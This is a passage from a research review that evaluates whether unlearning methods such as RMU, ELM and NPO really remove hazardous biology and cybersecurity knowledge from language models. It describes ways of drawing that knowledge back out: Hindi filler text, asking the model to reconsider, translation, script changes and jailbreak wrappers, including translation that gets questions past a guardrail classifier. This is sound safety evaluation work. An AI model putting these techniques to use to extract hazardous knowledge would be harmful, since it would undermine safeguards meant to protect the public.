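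A very simple change undid most of ELM's effect on Zephyr. Jang and colleagues placed a few paragraphs of meaningless Hindi text before each question and left the question in English. Accuracy rose from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model on the unchanged questions. This raised the recovered share from about 12% to 78%. The filler had nothing to do with biology, so it can't have supplied the answers.

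The result is also too large and too regular to be luck. The same text raised the letter-probability score of every other ELM model in the study:

| ELM model | Unchanged questions | With Hindi filler |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first version | 33.0% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, second version | 32.5% | 54.7% |

It is not clear why this works. English or Latin filler before the question raised the Zephyr model's score only to about 39%, so irrelevant text has some effect in any language, but Hindi has a much larger one. Translating the question itself into Hindi left the score unchanged at around 29%. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the model splits Hindi text into tokens may disrupt the suppression, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that unlearning often fails on wordings unlike its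 training text. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) found this for facts about famous people, and a prompt that opens with several paragraphs of Hindi looks very little like an English research paper. The grammatical type of a paraphrase may also matter, since Skow and colleagues (discussed in the next section) found that some types of English paraphrase leave more of the knowledge accessible than others.

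The probes recovered little from the ELM model's activations on the unchanged questions, but much more when the Hindi filler came first. The weights were the same both times, so the first result did not mean that the knowledge was gone. For RMU, the probes found nothing with or without the filler, but the ELM result makes this weaker evidence that RMU removed the knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, used a different kind of probe and found that the same RMU and ELM versions of Zephyr-7B both keep part of the knowledge.

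Changing single words may also work better against RMU than rewriting whole questions. When Łucki and colleagues altered words in the biology questions, the gap in scores between the RMU model and the original model shrank to 2.2 points at one setting. This doesn't necessarily mean the RMU model fully recovered, because the gap can also shrink when the original model does worse on garbled questions.

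### How far answer format explains the earlier results

Jang and colleagues conclude that many recoveries in earlier work are "better explained by output formatting issues rather than genuine knowledge retrieval". They reason that when unusable replies count as wrong, a rewording can raise the score just by getting the model to answer with a letter, even a random one.

Both teams translated the questions into Hindi and tested the same published RMU model, so their results can be compared directly, and they seem to disagree. In Doshi and Stickland's test, the score doubled from 14.6% to 29.3%. In Jang and colleagues' test, it rose from 14.3% to 15.9% with one translation and to 17.6% with another.

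Almost all of the difference comes from how often the model answered. Doshi and Stickland got usable answers to 91% of the Hindi questions and Jang and colleagues to just over half, perhaps because their translations or prompt templates differed. If unusable answers are counted as guesses instead, Doshi and Stickland's figures become 30.3% before translation and 31.5% after, and Jang and colleagues' become 30.1% before and 28.2% or 29.7% after. Counted this way, asking this model in Hindi recovered almost nothing in either experiment.

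The format explanation is convincing for RMU on the WMDP questions, but not for Llama with LLMU or for ELM. Llama with LLMU's added answers were right almost twice as often as guesses would be. ELM models usually replied with a proper letter from the start but chose the wrong one. Scoring rules that ignore format would still show ELM's jump to 57%, as the letter probabilities did.

The teams also got different results with worked examples. Jang and colleagues put five examples before the question and saw no recovery from either RMU or ELM, whereas five examples were among the most effective changes in Doshi and Stickland's study. But Doshi and Stickland took their examples from unrelated subjects, while Jang and colleagues took theirs from the WMDP biology set. This difference probably matters a lot for RMU, since five hazard questions may trigger its distortion of the activations before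 the model reaches the test question.

### Questions in the middle of a conversation

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether ordinary conversation over several turns brings hazard answers back without an attempted attack. They again used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. For each model, they tested gradient ascent and NPO alone, with normal training on harmless text (GD), and with a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless text (KL). They also tested a published RMU version of each model.

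Pan and Wang always took the most probable option letter as the model's answer, so a gain in their results cannot come from a change in how often the model answers. This avoids the main problem with the earlier figures.

In the first experiment, a simple program played the user. Before the hazard question under test, it asked the model five other questions, confirming each correct answer and supplying the right one after a mistake. These five were either hazard or sociology questions, and either multiple-choice or open-ended. The table gives biology scores for the original models and some of the unlearned ones.

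| Model | No dialogue | Hazard, with options | Hazard, open-ended | Sociology, with options | Sociology, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.3% | 73.9% | 73.1% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.1% | 25.5% | 26.2% | 25.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama, NPO with KL | 25.8% | 33.0% | 32.4% | 33.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama, RMU | 27.2% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr, original | 62.5% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
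| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 25.1% | 33.6% | 24.7% | 31.3% | 25.5% |
| Zephyr, NPO with KL | 25.0% | 35.0% | 24.8% | 26.1% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0% | 25.3% | 26.5% | 29.9% | 30.0% |

Most of the gradient ascent and NPO models improved after at least one kind of dialogue, but not by much. The largest gain was ten points, for Zephyr with NPO and KL. On the cybersecurity questions, no unlearned model gained more than about 4.5 points. The format of the earlier questions mattered most for Zephyr, which recovered only when those questions had answer options, as the test question did. Most of the Llama models improved whatever the subject or format of the earlier questions, even after open-ended questions on sociology.

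The general-knowledge scores make the gains harder to interpret. Pan and Wang ran the same dialogues before MMLU questions. Even without dialogue, the gradient ascent and NPO models scored only 23% to 30%, against 55% to 57% for the originals, so they had lost the ability to answer almost anything. Dialogue helped them on MMLU too. After sociology questions with options, Llama with NPO and KL rose from 28.4% to 36.9%, slightly more than it rose on the hazard questions. Dialogue seems to have partly restored the model's general ability to answer questions, including the hazard questions.

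The reverse happened with RMU. Its models scored 54% to 55% on MMLU before any dialogue and 23% to 25% after five hazard questions. Their hazard scores also fell after these dialogues, but because the models had broken down, not because they had forgotten more. The sociology dialogues are a fairer test because they left the RMU models' general knowledge intact. After those dialogues, the models' hazard scores stayed between 28% and 30%, which agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that RMU resists rewording.

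Pan and Wang also replaced the dialogue with five fixed questions and their correct answers. Multiple-choice hazard examples helped more than the conversations had, raising the best Llama and Zephyr models to about 38%. Open-ended hazard examples barely helped Zephyr and helped Llama only a little, and multiple-choice sociology examples often helped more than they did. For most of these models, seeing the format helped more than seeing text on the right subject. RMU fell to between 25% and 26% after multiple-choice hazard examples, as one would expect if such examples trigger the distortion.

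### Asking the model to think again

Pan and Wang got much larger recoveries by asking the same question twice. In the simplest version, the user asked the model to reconsider its answer carefully, without saying whether it was right. Llama with NPO and normal training on harmless text rose from 25.4% to 52.8% in biology, while the original model fell from 66.9% to 65.5% after the same request. Comparing the second answers gives a recovered share of 69%. Because the request contained no information about the question, this is strong evidence that the model already had the answers.

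The other Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO reached between 41% and 51% this way. The Zephyr models recovered less, and the best reached 36.6%. On the cybersecurity questions, where the original Llama model scores only about 41%, the best unlearned version reached 34.3%.

In another version, the user told the model that its first answer was wrong, and the evaluators removed that answer from the options. This helps the model, because guessing among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time. The gradient ascent and NPO models chose correctly on 51% to 68% of the biology questions they had first got wrong, far more than by guessing. The RMU models chose correctly on 35% and 37%, barely more than by guessing.

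The original models chose correctly only about half the time on their second attempts, which covered only the hard questions because the models had already answered the easier ones correctly. Their score therefore does not mean that the unlearned models knew more.

Much of the pattern may be explained by models choosing one letter by default. In the dialogue experiment, a score of exactly 24.67% recurs across models trained with different unlearning methods, as would happen if each model chose the same letter for every question. When that letter was removed, the model would then have had to choose among the other three, and its knowledge could affect the choice. If so, taking the most probable letter as the answer can hide knowledge completely when training has made one letter more probable than the rest. An evaluator can check for this by counting how often a model picks each option, or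 by shuffling the options and asking again.

RMU's stability under these follow-up questions is hard to interpret. When the user told the original Llama model that an answer was wrong, it changed the answer almost every time. The RMU version changed only 17.6% of its wrong answers. It kept its low score partly because it hardly reacted to what the user said.

The gradient ascent and NPO models became equally unresponsive when Pan and Wang strengthened the unlearning by raising the learning rate (the size of each training step). Less knowledge came back in the second round, but the models also stopped changing their answers. Pan and Wang attributed this to rigid behaviour rather than deeper forgetting. The experiment cannot clearly separate the two, since a model that repeats itself regardless of the prompt would give the same results whether or not the knowledge remained.

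## Does asking in another language bring the answers back?

Asking in another language often brings back facts that a model has unlearned, but nearly all the evidence comes from facts about invented people or planted news stories. There is little direct evidence on hazard questions, and it is mixed. In Doshi and Stickland's tests, Hindi translation raised one model's biology score from 3.0% to 37.4% but barely changed the published RMU model's score.

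### Measuring what is left in 174 languages

Skow and colleagues ran the broadest study of the problem. They worked with three small models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and followed the same procedure each time:

1. Teach the model new facts in one language. Most came from TOFU, a public set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors.
2. Train a second copy on the same data without the tenth of the facts that the first model will have to forget.
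3. Unlearn those facts in the language of teaching, and stop once about 95% of the access there is gone.
4. Ask for the facts in other languages.

The team taught each model separately in 27 languages and applied three unlearning methods to each result, which gave 243 unlearned models. Another 44 came from versions of Tiny Aya taught in three languages at once, for a total of 287. The questions covered 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of which are low-resource, meaning little text exists for training models in them.

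A route is a pair of languages, one for the question and one for the answer. A Hindi question with an English answer is one route, and a Hindi question with a Hindi answer is another. For each route, Skow and colleagues fed the model the correct answer piece by piece and recorded how probable the model had considered each next piece. They adjusted the result for length, averaged it over the facts, and turned it into a measure called residual access:

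$$R = \frac{p_{\text{U}} - p_{\text{O}}}{p_{\text{FT}} - p_{\text{O}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{U}}$ is the probability of the correct answer in the unlearned model, $p_{\text{O}}$ is the probability in the copy that never saw the facts, and $p_{\text{FT}}$ is the probability in the taught model before unlearning. A value of 0 means the unlearned model matches the copy that never saw the facts, and 1 means unlearning did not change the probability. For example, if $p_{\text{U}}$ were 0.35, $p_{\text{O}}$ 0.10 and $p_{\text{FT}}$ 0.60, the residual access would be 0.25/0.50, or 50%. The formula is a version of the recovered share.

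Stopping every method at the same point keeps the comparison fair. Otherwise, a method could appear to work better across languages only because it ran for longer.

### Results by method

The table shows the share of access that each method removed, averaged over the models taught in one language. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO that doesn't use the frozen reference model.

| Measure | RMU | SimNPO | GradDiff |
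|---|---|---|---|
| Removed in the same language | 100.2% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Removed with the question translated | 91.1% | 91.0% | 96.4% |
| Removed with question and answer translated | 63.5% | 81.8% | 110.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 18.0% | 30.0% | 71.1% |
| Access left in the worst language | 75.4% | 49.2% | 26.2% |

RMU seemed to work perfectly in the language used for unlearning but did worst in other languages. It reached 90% removal in only 18% of them, and in the worst one the model kept about 75% of its access to the unlearned knowledge. Most of the gap appeared only when the answers were also in another language. An evaluator who translated only the questions would have found less than a tenth of the access remaining, compared with more than a third if the answers were in the new language too. Translated multiple-choice questions probably fall in between,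 because the model has to recognise the answer in the new language but replies with a letter.

The worst-language figures are partly due to chance. For most models, between 36 and 117 other languages qualified for the comparison, and the highest of that many noisy ratios will be too high. But chance can't explain why Russian was the worst language for 27 of 70 RMU models. With SimNPO, no language was the worst for more than five of 70 models, so its 49.2% may be due more to chance.

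GradDiff's figures are less trustworthy than they look, because removal of 110.5% means the unlearned models gave the right answers a lower probability than models that had never seen them. Forgetting alone would not do that, so gradient ascent may have suppressed the answers or damaged the models' ability to write in those languages, as it damaged general knowledge in Pan and Wang's experiments.

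Residual probability matters only if the model also writes the answer. Skow and colleagues tested whether it does, using models they had taught the facts in six languages. After SimNPO unlearning in English only, another language model judged that 55.3% of the written answers revealed the whole fact. Unlearning in all six languages cut this to 13.7%, but the share of gibberish answers rose from 3.1% to 16.9%. On a sample, the judge agreed with a human rater 94.7% of the time about whether an answer revealed the whole fact.

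### The languages a model learned from

How far forgetting spreads to other languages seems to depend on how many languages the model learned the facts in. When Skow and colleagues taught models facts in one language and used SimNPO to unlearn them in that language, the models kept about 18% of their access to the facts in other languages, on average. When they taught the facts in six languages and unlearned them in one, the models kept between 72% and 88% of their access in the other five, depending on the model and the set of languages. After unlearning in three of the six, the models kept between 17% and 52% of their access in the other three.

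Choosing the three languages with COVER, the team's selection method, reduced the remaining access by between 7.8% and 27.3% compared with an average choice. On real news documents with human translations, the reduction was at most 6.1%, so effects found with invented facts may be smaller on natural text.

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger model, Aya-Expanse 8B. They taught it the TOFU facts in ten languages, then made it unlearn the facts about two of TOFU's fictional authors in one language at a time. Forgetting stayed mostly in that language, with some spread between close or well-resourced pairs such as English and French. All three unlearning methods (GradDiff, a GradDiff variant and NPO) produced similar patterns across languages. Grammatical similarity predicted the spread better than the other measures of distance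 between languages.

An earlier paper, *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety* (Lu and Koehn, 2024), varied the language of the training text. Lu and Koehn planted false claims in 100 news stories and trained Llama-3-8B on the real stories in English and the false ones in one of nine languages. The false claims spread unevenly across languages. A model trained on them in Hausa repeated them in 82 of 100 answers to Hausa questions and in at most 11 answers in any other language.

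They then unlearned the false stories by combining gradient ascent on them with ordinary training on the real ones. When the false stories had been in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers in every language the questions were asked in. The table gives the results for false stories in other languages.

| Language of the unlearning texts | Asked in English | Asked in the source language | Asked in other high-resource languages | Asked in other low-resource languages |
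|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55%, then no further fall | −63% | Smaller falls, some rises |
| Source language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Half English, half source | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

Unlearning in 20 unrelated languages increased false answers by 30% in English and by 117% in low-resource languages, although the second increase was from a low starting level. Lu and Koehn think that unlearning pushed the false claims from some languages into others.

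These results conflict less than they first appear to. Lu and Koehn's training objective is essentially GradDiff. In Skow and colleagues' tests, GradDiff was the method whose forgetting carried over best to other languages when a model had learned and unlearned the facts in a single language. Forgetting stayed within the languages used for unlearning when the model had learned the facts in several languages, or in a language that the unlearning texts left out.

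Applying these results to hazard questions is an inference. The unlearning texts for WMDP are mostly in English. If a model also learned the material from Russian or Chinese text, unlearning in English might leave much of it retrievable, and a re-test in English would miss it. But a model learns facts about invented authors in a few passes over a small dataset, whereas it builds up hazardous knowledge from many documents throughout training. Nobody has shown that the two kinds of knowledge spread across languages in the same way.

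Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, also reported that English-only unlearning barely carried over to other languages, and noted that low-resource languages had already been used to jailbreak GPT-4. They had BLOOM, a multilingual model, unlearn 32 English sentences, then measured how often it still correctly predicted the next token of the same sentences in other languages. This is weaker evidence about knowledge, because the model had apparently not memorised the sentences in the first place, so the score mostly measured general skill at predicting text. Before unlearning, the 3-billion-parameter version predicted 35.8% of the tokens in the 32 English sentences and 36.6% in other test sentences.

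### The same words in a different script

Changing only the script of a question can be enough to bring back an unlearned answer. In one of Skow and colleagues' examples, a Hindi question asks which genre an invented author mainly writes in. They had the model unlearn the fact using questions in Roman letters and answers in the usual Hindi script. The probability of the right answer then fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the Romanized question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Hindi script.

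The example is typical. In 16 runs with two model families, unlearning lowered the probability of the answers far more when the test questions used the same script as the unlearning questions. The extra drop was roughly 400-fold for SimNPO and 4,000-fold for RMU. The language, words and fact were the same in both scripts, so the methods had mainly cut the link between one written form and the answer.

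The phrasing of a question in English also matters, but less than the language. Skow and colleagues sorted rewrites into 25 types, including one that leaves the wording unchanged, and compared how probable each type made the right answer after unlearning with SimNPO. Rewrites that changed a modal verb, such as "can" or "might", came first in all three model families and won 67.6% of comparisons with other types. They had won even more, 77.7%, before unlearning, so this wording seems to make the answers easier to produce in general.

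Changing the structure of the text raised the score from 37.3% to 44.2%, and turning questions into commands or statements also helped. Only swapping words for synonyms lowered scores by five to seven points. An evaluator with time for only a few English rewrites should probably change the form of the request rather than its vocabulary. The evidence is weak, because each comparison uses only 12 to 92 questions.

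### Poor language skills can look like forgetting

A low score in Somali may mean that unlearning removed the facts or that the model can't read Somali. Before any unlearning, the Llama model in Skow and colleagues' study scored 83.6% in English and 25.2% in Somali on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question. Its score on almost any Somali test would be close to chance.

A model can also read a language well and still fail to recall a fact when asked in that language. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports scores for a Gemma 2 model that had learned a set of facts in English. Before unlearning, it scored 97 when asked in English, 86 in German, 47 in Russian and 12 in Chinese. A score of 10 in Chinese after unlearning would therefore be very weak evidence that the unlearning had worked.

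Testing the original model on the same translated questions deals with both problems. If the original scores well and the unlearned model scores at chance, unlearning has affected answers in that language, through either forgetting or suppression. If both score at chance, the original showed no knowledge in that language for unlearning to remove. For this reason, Skow and colleagues excluded every route on which the taught model gave the right answer a probability below 0.10, or less than 0.05 above the never-taught copy. RMU's 18% therefore covers only languages in which the taught model showed some knowledge of the answers. The ratio is still unreliable near the cut-off, where an error of 0.01 in one probability moves residual access by as much as 20 percentage points.

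A separate language test is a poor substitute for trying the questions in each language, because it can rule out a useful one. The Llama model scored 22.9% in Portuguese on Belebele, a reading test, which is slightly below chance. Yet when Skow and colleagues translated only the question, Portuguese was the third best of the languages they tried for drawing facts out of models of this family. The low reading score probably had a cause other than weak Portuguese, such as the test's answer format.

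Unlearning can also damage a language skill the original model had. To guard against this, Lu and Koehn asked questions about the real news stories and stopped unlearning if the quality of the answers fell by more than 20%. An evaluator can make the same check by translating harmless questions along with the hazard questions.

The confound also affects how much weight to give a failure in each language. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) introduces a Knowledge Persistence Score, which is above zero when facts that a model no longer gives in one language survive in others. After NPO unlearning in several languages, the score for languages left out of the unlearning was 0.05 when the facts were missing in English, but between 0.13 and 0.19 when they were missing in Tamil. The Tamil scores were likely higher because the model sometimes still had the fact but its Tamil was too weak to give it.

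### Translated hazard questions

*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new method, NSRU, on translated WMDP questions. NSRU trains the model to give a prepared safe reply to hazardous questions and makes the original answer less probable. It also restricts the changes to activation directions that harmless text hardly uses, to protect the model's other abilities.

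On Zephyr-7B, NSRU lowered biology accuracy from 63.6% to 27.3% and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.7% to 27.7%, while MMLU fell by at most about a point. When Ju and colleagues asked the questions in Chinese, Spanish and Russian, biology scores stayed between 24.4% and 24.7%, and no translation raised the cybersecurity score above its English level of 27.2%. Russian and Chinese were good choices for this test because they were among the languages in which Skow and colleagues' RMU models most often kept the most access to the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove.

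The team also wrapped the questions in three kinds of jailbreak prompt, including role-play. The best biology score was 26.6%, a recovered share of 4%. The best cybersecurity score was 29.5%, only 2.3 points higher than without a jailbreak. But the original model's score in this subject was already low, so the recovered share roughly doubled, from 11% to 23%. Some of the rise may come from taking the best of three scores.

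The translated scores may not show that the knowledge is missing, because Ju and colleagues don't report how the original Zephyr-7B scored on the translated questions. If it scored 50% in Chinese, a low score for the modified model would be strong evidence, but if it scored only 28%, there was little to recover and the modified model would probably have scored low anyway.

The biology scores are also suspiciously close, differing by only three questions out of 1,273. Three independent sets of guesses would be that close about 1% of the time. The highest score, 24.67%, is the same one that kept recurring in Pan and Wang's experiments, so NSRU's model may also have defaulted to a single answer letter in translation, which would hide any knowledge it still had.

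Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, also translated WMDP biology questions into Spanish and Russian. Their method, Targeted Reasoning Unlearning (TRU), trains the model to reason about whether a question falls within a forbidden subject and then refuse. Another language model graded the replies from 0 to 10 for how relevant, how clearly negative and how helpful they were. The average grade fell from 7.01 to 6.77 in Spanish and 6.54 in Russian. These grades show that the model kept refusing politely, but they don't measure whether it still knew the answers.

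Liao and colleagues quote a Spanish reply from an NPO model to illustrate the weakness of older methods, and say the model still reveals the knowledge. But the reply is a garbled story about a surgical patient that doesn't answer the question, so it is evidence that the model is broken rather than that translation recovered the knowledge.

### How much a method's own authors can show

NSRU and TRU both passed tests that their own authors designed. A pass on such a test is much weaker evidence than a failure, because researchers choose the languages and prompts, can stop looking once the method holds up, and have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Neither team tested the other unlearned models on the translated questions, so neither showed that its translations could recover anything from a model that still had the knowledge.

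The same method can also give very different results when another group runs it. Liao and colleagues report that TRU lowered Zephyr-7B's quality on general questions by only 3.9%. When Ju and colleagues applied TRU to the same model for biology, its MMLU accuracy fell from 57.7% to 28.0%. With their version of RMU, the model scored 23.0% on MMLU, compared with 57.1% in the work of Li and colleagues, who invented RMU. The measures and settings differ, but gaps this large mean that at least some of the runs did not represent the method well. NSRU needs a test by people who are trying to break it, and that test should include the original model's scores in every language.

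### Filters that work in one language

Translating a question can also get it past a safeguard outside the model. *ICCU* compares its filter with a guardrail classifier, a simple program trained to recognise forbidden questions from a language model's internal representation of them. The questions were about TOFU's invented authors, not hazards. The table gives the share of forbidden questions each filter blocked when a tenth of TOFU was forbidden.

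| Form of the question | Guardrail classifier | ICCU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 92.5% |
| Paraphrased | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| French | 49.2% | 93.8% |
| Portuguese | 11.5% | 92.5% |
| Russian | 11.3% | 94.5% |

The classifier handled paraphrases well but almost stopped working in Portuguese and Russian. ICCU uses a multilingual embedding model (a program that turns text into numbers representing its meaning) to compare each question with stored topics. Its blocking rate held up, but it also blocked 4.9% of harmless questions in Russian, compared with 0.6% of the originals. This is another test by a method's own developers, who also adapted the classifier for the comparison.

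A model tested through a filter like this classifier could score near chance on hazard questions in English and close to its unfiltered score in Russian. The model would be the same in both cases and the difference would come from the filter, so an evaluator who can switch the filter off should run the translated questions with it on and with it off.

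## Does it matter whether the model picks an option or writes the answer?

The format matters a lot because picking from four options only requires a model to recognise the right answer, while writing one requires it to recall the answer, and unlearning can damage one ability but spare the other. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found this when they tried to make Llama-3.1-8B forget WMDP facts. Training objectives that acted on the model's final output strongly prevented it from recalling the hazardous answers, but it could still recognise them among options. Objectives that acted on its activations removed both abilities.

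Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, measured a similar split in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They separately used GradDiff, RMU and their own method, LIRA, to make the model unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. LIRA trains the model to process a hazardous request internally as if it were harmless. They then measured the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice WMDP cybersecurity questions and its prediction error on correct written answers to other questions drawn from the unlearning texts.

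| Method | Accuracy with options | Prediction error, hazardous written answers | Prediction error, harmless computing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | −1.1 points | +35.5 | +1.9 |
| RMU | −24.0 points | +1.7 | No change |
| LIRA | −21.2 points | +5.4 | No change |

GradDiff affected written answers far more than the other methods did. It raised the model's prediction error on those answers by 35.5, so the model would practically never write them, yet it still picked the right option about as often as before. RMU showed the opposite pattern, with a large fall in accuracy and only a small rise in prediction error. The two measures used different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. GradDiff also made harmless computing answers harder for the model to predict, a sign of wider damage.

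A model can also pick the right option from the wording alone, without knowing the answer. Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma 2 9B correctly answered more than 63% of multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors before it had learned anything about them. The example they print is about how an author uses her Chilean background in her novels. It has six options, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Five are worded in ways that mark them as mistaken or unrelated to her background, and only the sixth has her drawing on Chile's history and culture. Easley and Farquhar removed every question of this kind before testing.

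Open questions avoid such clues and make lucky guesses very unlikely, but someone has to grade the replies. A strict grader may reject a correct answer in unfamiliar words, and a lenient one may accept a vague answer. The model also has more room to refuse or ramble. Epifantsev and colleagues found that an instruction to reply with only a letter makes refusals much rarer. A model trained to refuse can therefore score well with options and badly without them, even though its knowledge is the same.

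Adding a fifth option, "don't know", makes a multiple-choice test slightly more like an open-ended one, because the model doesn't have to commit to an answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* uses such a test in six layouts, one of which reminds the model to choose the fifth option if it isn't confident. Comparing the layouts shows whether a model's apparent ignorance depends on how the prompt presents that option.

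### Twelve unlearning methods in both formats

The broadest comparison of the formats is *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a benchmark study from October 2025, since revised for a conference in February 2027. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on WMDP, both with answer options and with written answers.

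The team graded the written answers with a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. A reply counted as correct if it implied the reference answer. Two worked examples in the prompt showed the tested model how to answer briefly, so that it would be less likely to lose a point for bad formatting. The team repeated the grading with a larger model of the same kind and with GPT-4o mini. The table gives the share of answers that the small grader and GPT-4o mini each marked correct.

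| Method | Small grader | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 62% |
| GradDiff | 3% | 1% |
| NPO | 2% | 1% |
| SimNPO and two hardened versions of NPO | 0% | 0% |
| RMU | 16% | 12% |
| Representation Rerouting | 18% | 15% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 21% | 17% |
| TAR | 0% | 0% |
| ELM | 38% | 31% |
| DPO, trained to refuse | 24% | 25% |
| IDK+AP, trained to say it doesn't know | 7% | 8% |

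NPO and RMU scored almost the same when the model picked from options (28% and 27%), but RMU looked clearly worse when the model wrote its answers, scoring 16% to NPO's 2%. ELM looked worst of all, keeping more than half of the original model's score. The refusal-trained methods did worse than the others with options, but their results on written answers varied widely.

NPO's near-zero score is poor evidence of forgetting, because the model could hardly write coherent text. In Fan and colleagues' sample reply, it repeats a meaningless fragment. Its output scores made all four option letters improbable, and the most probable tokens were pieces of gibberish. RMU's sample reply also failed to answer the question, but its scores for the letters looked more like the original model's, though ranked in a different order.

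The damage from NPO was clearer in a second comparison, on the larger model Qwen2.5-14B. After NPO, the model scored 72% on MMLU, close to the 76% it scored after RMU. But it solved none of the mathematics word problems in a test that required written solutions, while the RMU version solved 90%. An evaluator who checked only MMLU would have missed this damage. The gap on written hazard answers was much smaller than in the first comparison, with 28% for NPO and 34% for RMU.

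Another problem with the written scores is that the "open" prompts may still have contained the options. In the printed example, the original model's written reply starts with the letter B and repeats option B word for word, which it could hardly have done without seeing the list. Its overall score of 70% is also close to the scores other researchers found for the same model with options (67% in Pan and Wang's tests and 71% in Doshi and Stickland's), and one would expect a lower score without them.

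If the options were visible, a model that knew nothing and copied one at random would be right about 25% of the time. RMU's 16% and DPO's 24% would then be no sign of surviving knowledge, but ELM's 38% still would be.

Fan and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests "can overstate effectiveness and obscure over-forgetting". Their results support the second claim well. The first claim depends on scores like RMU's 16%, and the test needs to be repeated with the options definitely left out of the model's input.

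### Fill-in-the-blank and odd-one-out questions

Other formats fall between picking a letter and writing a free answer. ReLU, a suite that Joshi and colleagues published in 2024, tests the same facts in several of these formats, including fill-in-the-blank sentences and odd-one-out lists. Ju and colleagues ran it on six unlearning methods, using TOFU's invented authors rather than hazard questions. For the blanks, they recorded the probability the model gave to the missing text.

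| Method | Blanks, forgotten facts | Blanks, kept facts | Odd one out, forgotten facts | Multiple choice, kept facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0% | Almost 0% | 33% | 26.5% |
| GradDiff | 0% | Almost 0% | 35% | 26.4% |
| NPO | 0.50% | 1.7% | 25% | 39.4% |
| RMU | 0.14% | 0.56% | 28% | 23.9% |
| TRU | 0% | 6.1% | 25% | 33.9% |
| NSRU | 0.001% | 8.8% | 21% | 55.8% |

On the fill-in-the-blank test, every method seems to have worked if one looks only at the facts the models were meant to forget. Only TRU and NSRU, which is Ju and colleagues' own method, show a large difference between those facts and the ones the models were meant to keep. Gradient ascent and GradDiff wiped out both. RMU's model gave the missing text a probability of only 0.56% even for kept facts, so an evaluator can learn very little from its 0.14% for forgotten facts.

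The odd-one-out scores are harder to interpret. The gradient ascent and GradDiff models scored highest, but they are unlikely to have recalled the forgotten facts, because they did about as well as guessing on multiple-choice questions about facts they were supposed to keep. Ju and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign of recovered knowledge. If the lists had four items, most of the scores are also close to chance. Ju and colleagues don't give the original model's score in these formats, so we can't tell how well a model that still had the knowledge would do.

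Ye and colleagues built a similar benchmark around 200 real people. It asks about each person in several forms, such as plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and multiple-choice questions. They included multiple choice to catch unlearning that doesn't carry over to different answer tokens. For example, a model may have learned to avoid a name but still be able to pick the letter beside it. Lynch and colleagues explained the Harry Potter model's good trivia scores in much the same way.

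### What else a WMDP score measures

Some WMDP questions are easy to guess. Sondej and Yang noticed this after unlearning cybersecurity facts from a model and then attacking it with further training on different facts from the same field. Among the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, the correct option was the longest 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other seven questions. In one case, the name of a software setting made its function almost obvious.

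The samples, 11 of 21 questions against one of seven, are so small that a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time. But if length or wording helps a model choose, an attack can raise its score by making it better at using such clues. Part of the apparent recovery would then not reflect hazardous knowledge.

Other questions test knowledge that nobody would want to remove. Easley and Farquhar had people read 128 of the WMDP cybersecurity questions, and they judged 20 to be harmless. Some asked about everyday computer commands, such as the one for changing a file's permissions. A model that had lost all of the dangerous knowledge and nothing else should still answer these as well as before, so its score should stay above 25%. If $h$ is the harmless share of the questions and $a$ is the model's accuracy on them, the expected score is

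$$F = 0.25\,(1-h) + a\,h.$$

Gemma 2 9B had scored 58% on the cybersecurity questions before unlearning. Easley and Farquhar assumed that it did equally well on the harmless ones, which gives

$$F = \frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} = \frac{38.6}{128} \approx 30\%.$$

This is probably too low, because the harmless questions tend to be basic. If the model got all 20 right, the result would be 47/128, or about 37%, which matches LIRA's result. The sample size also adds some uncertainty. With 20 harmless questions out of 128, the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%, which would put the lower estimate between 28% and 33%.

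The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which started at 44.0%, gives 28.0%. Li and colleagues' RMU version scored 28.2%, which by this estimate is about as low as a perfectly targeted method would take it. A cybersecurity score of exactly 25% should make an evaluator suspect that the model has also lost harmless knowledge or has stopped working properly.

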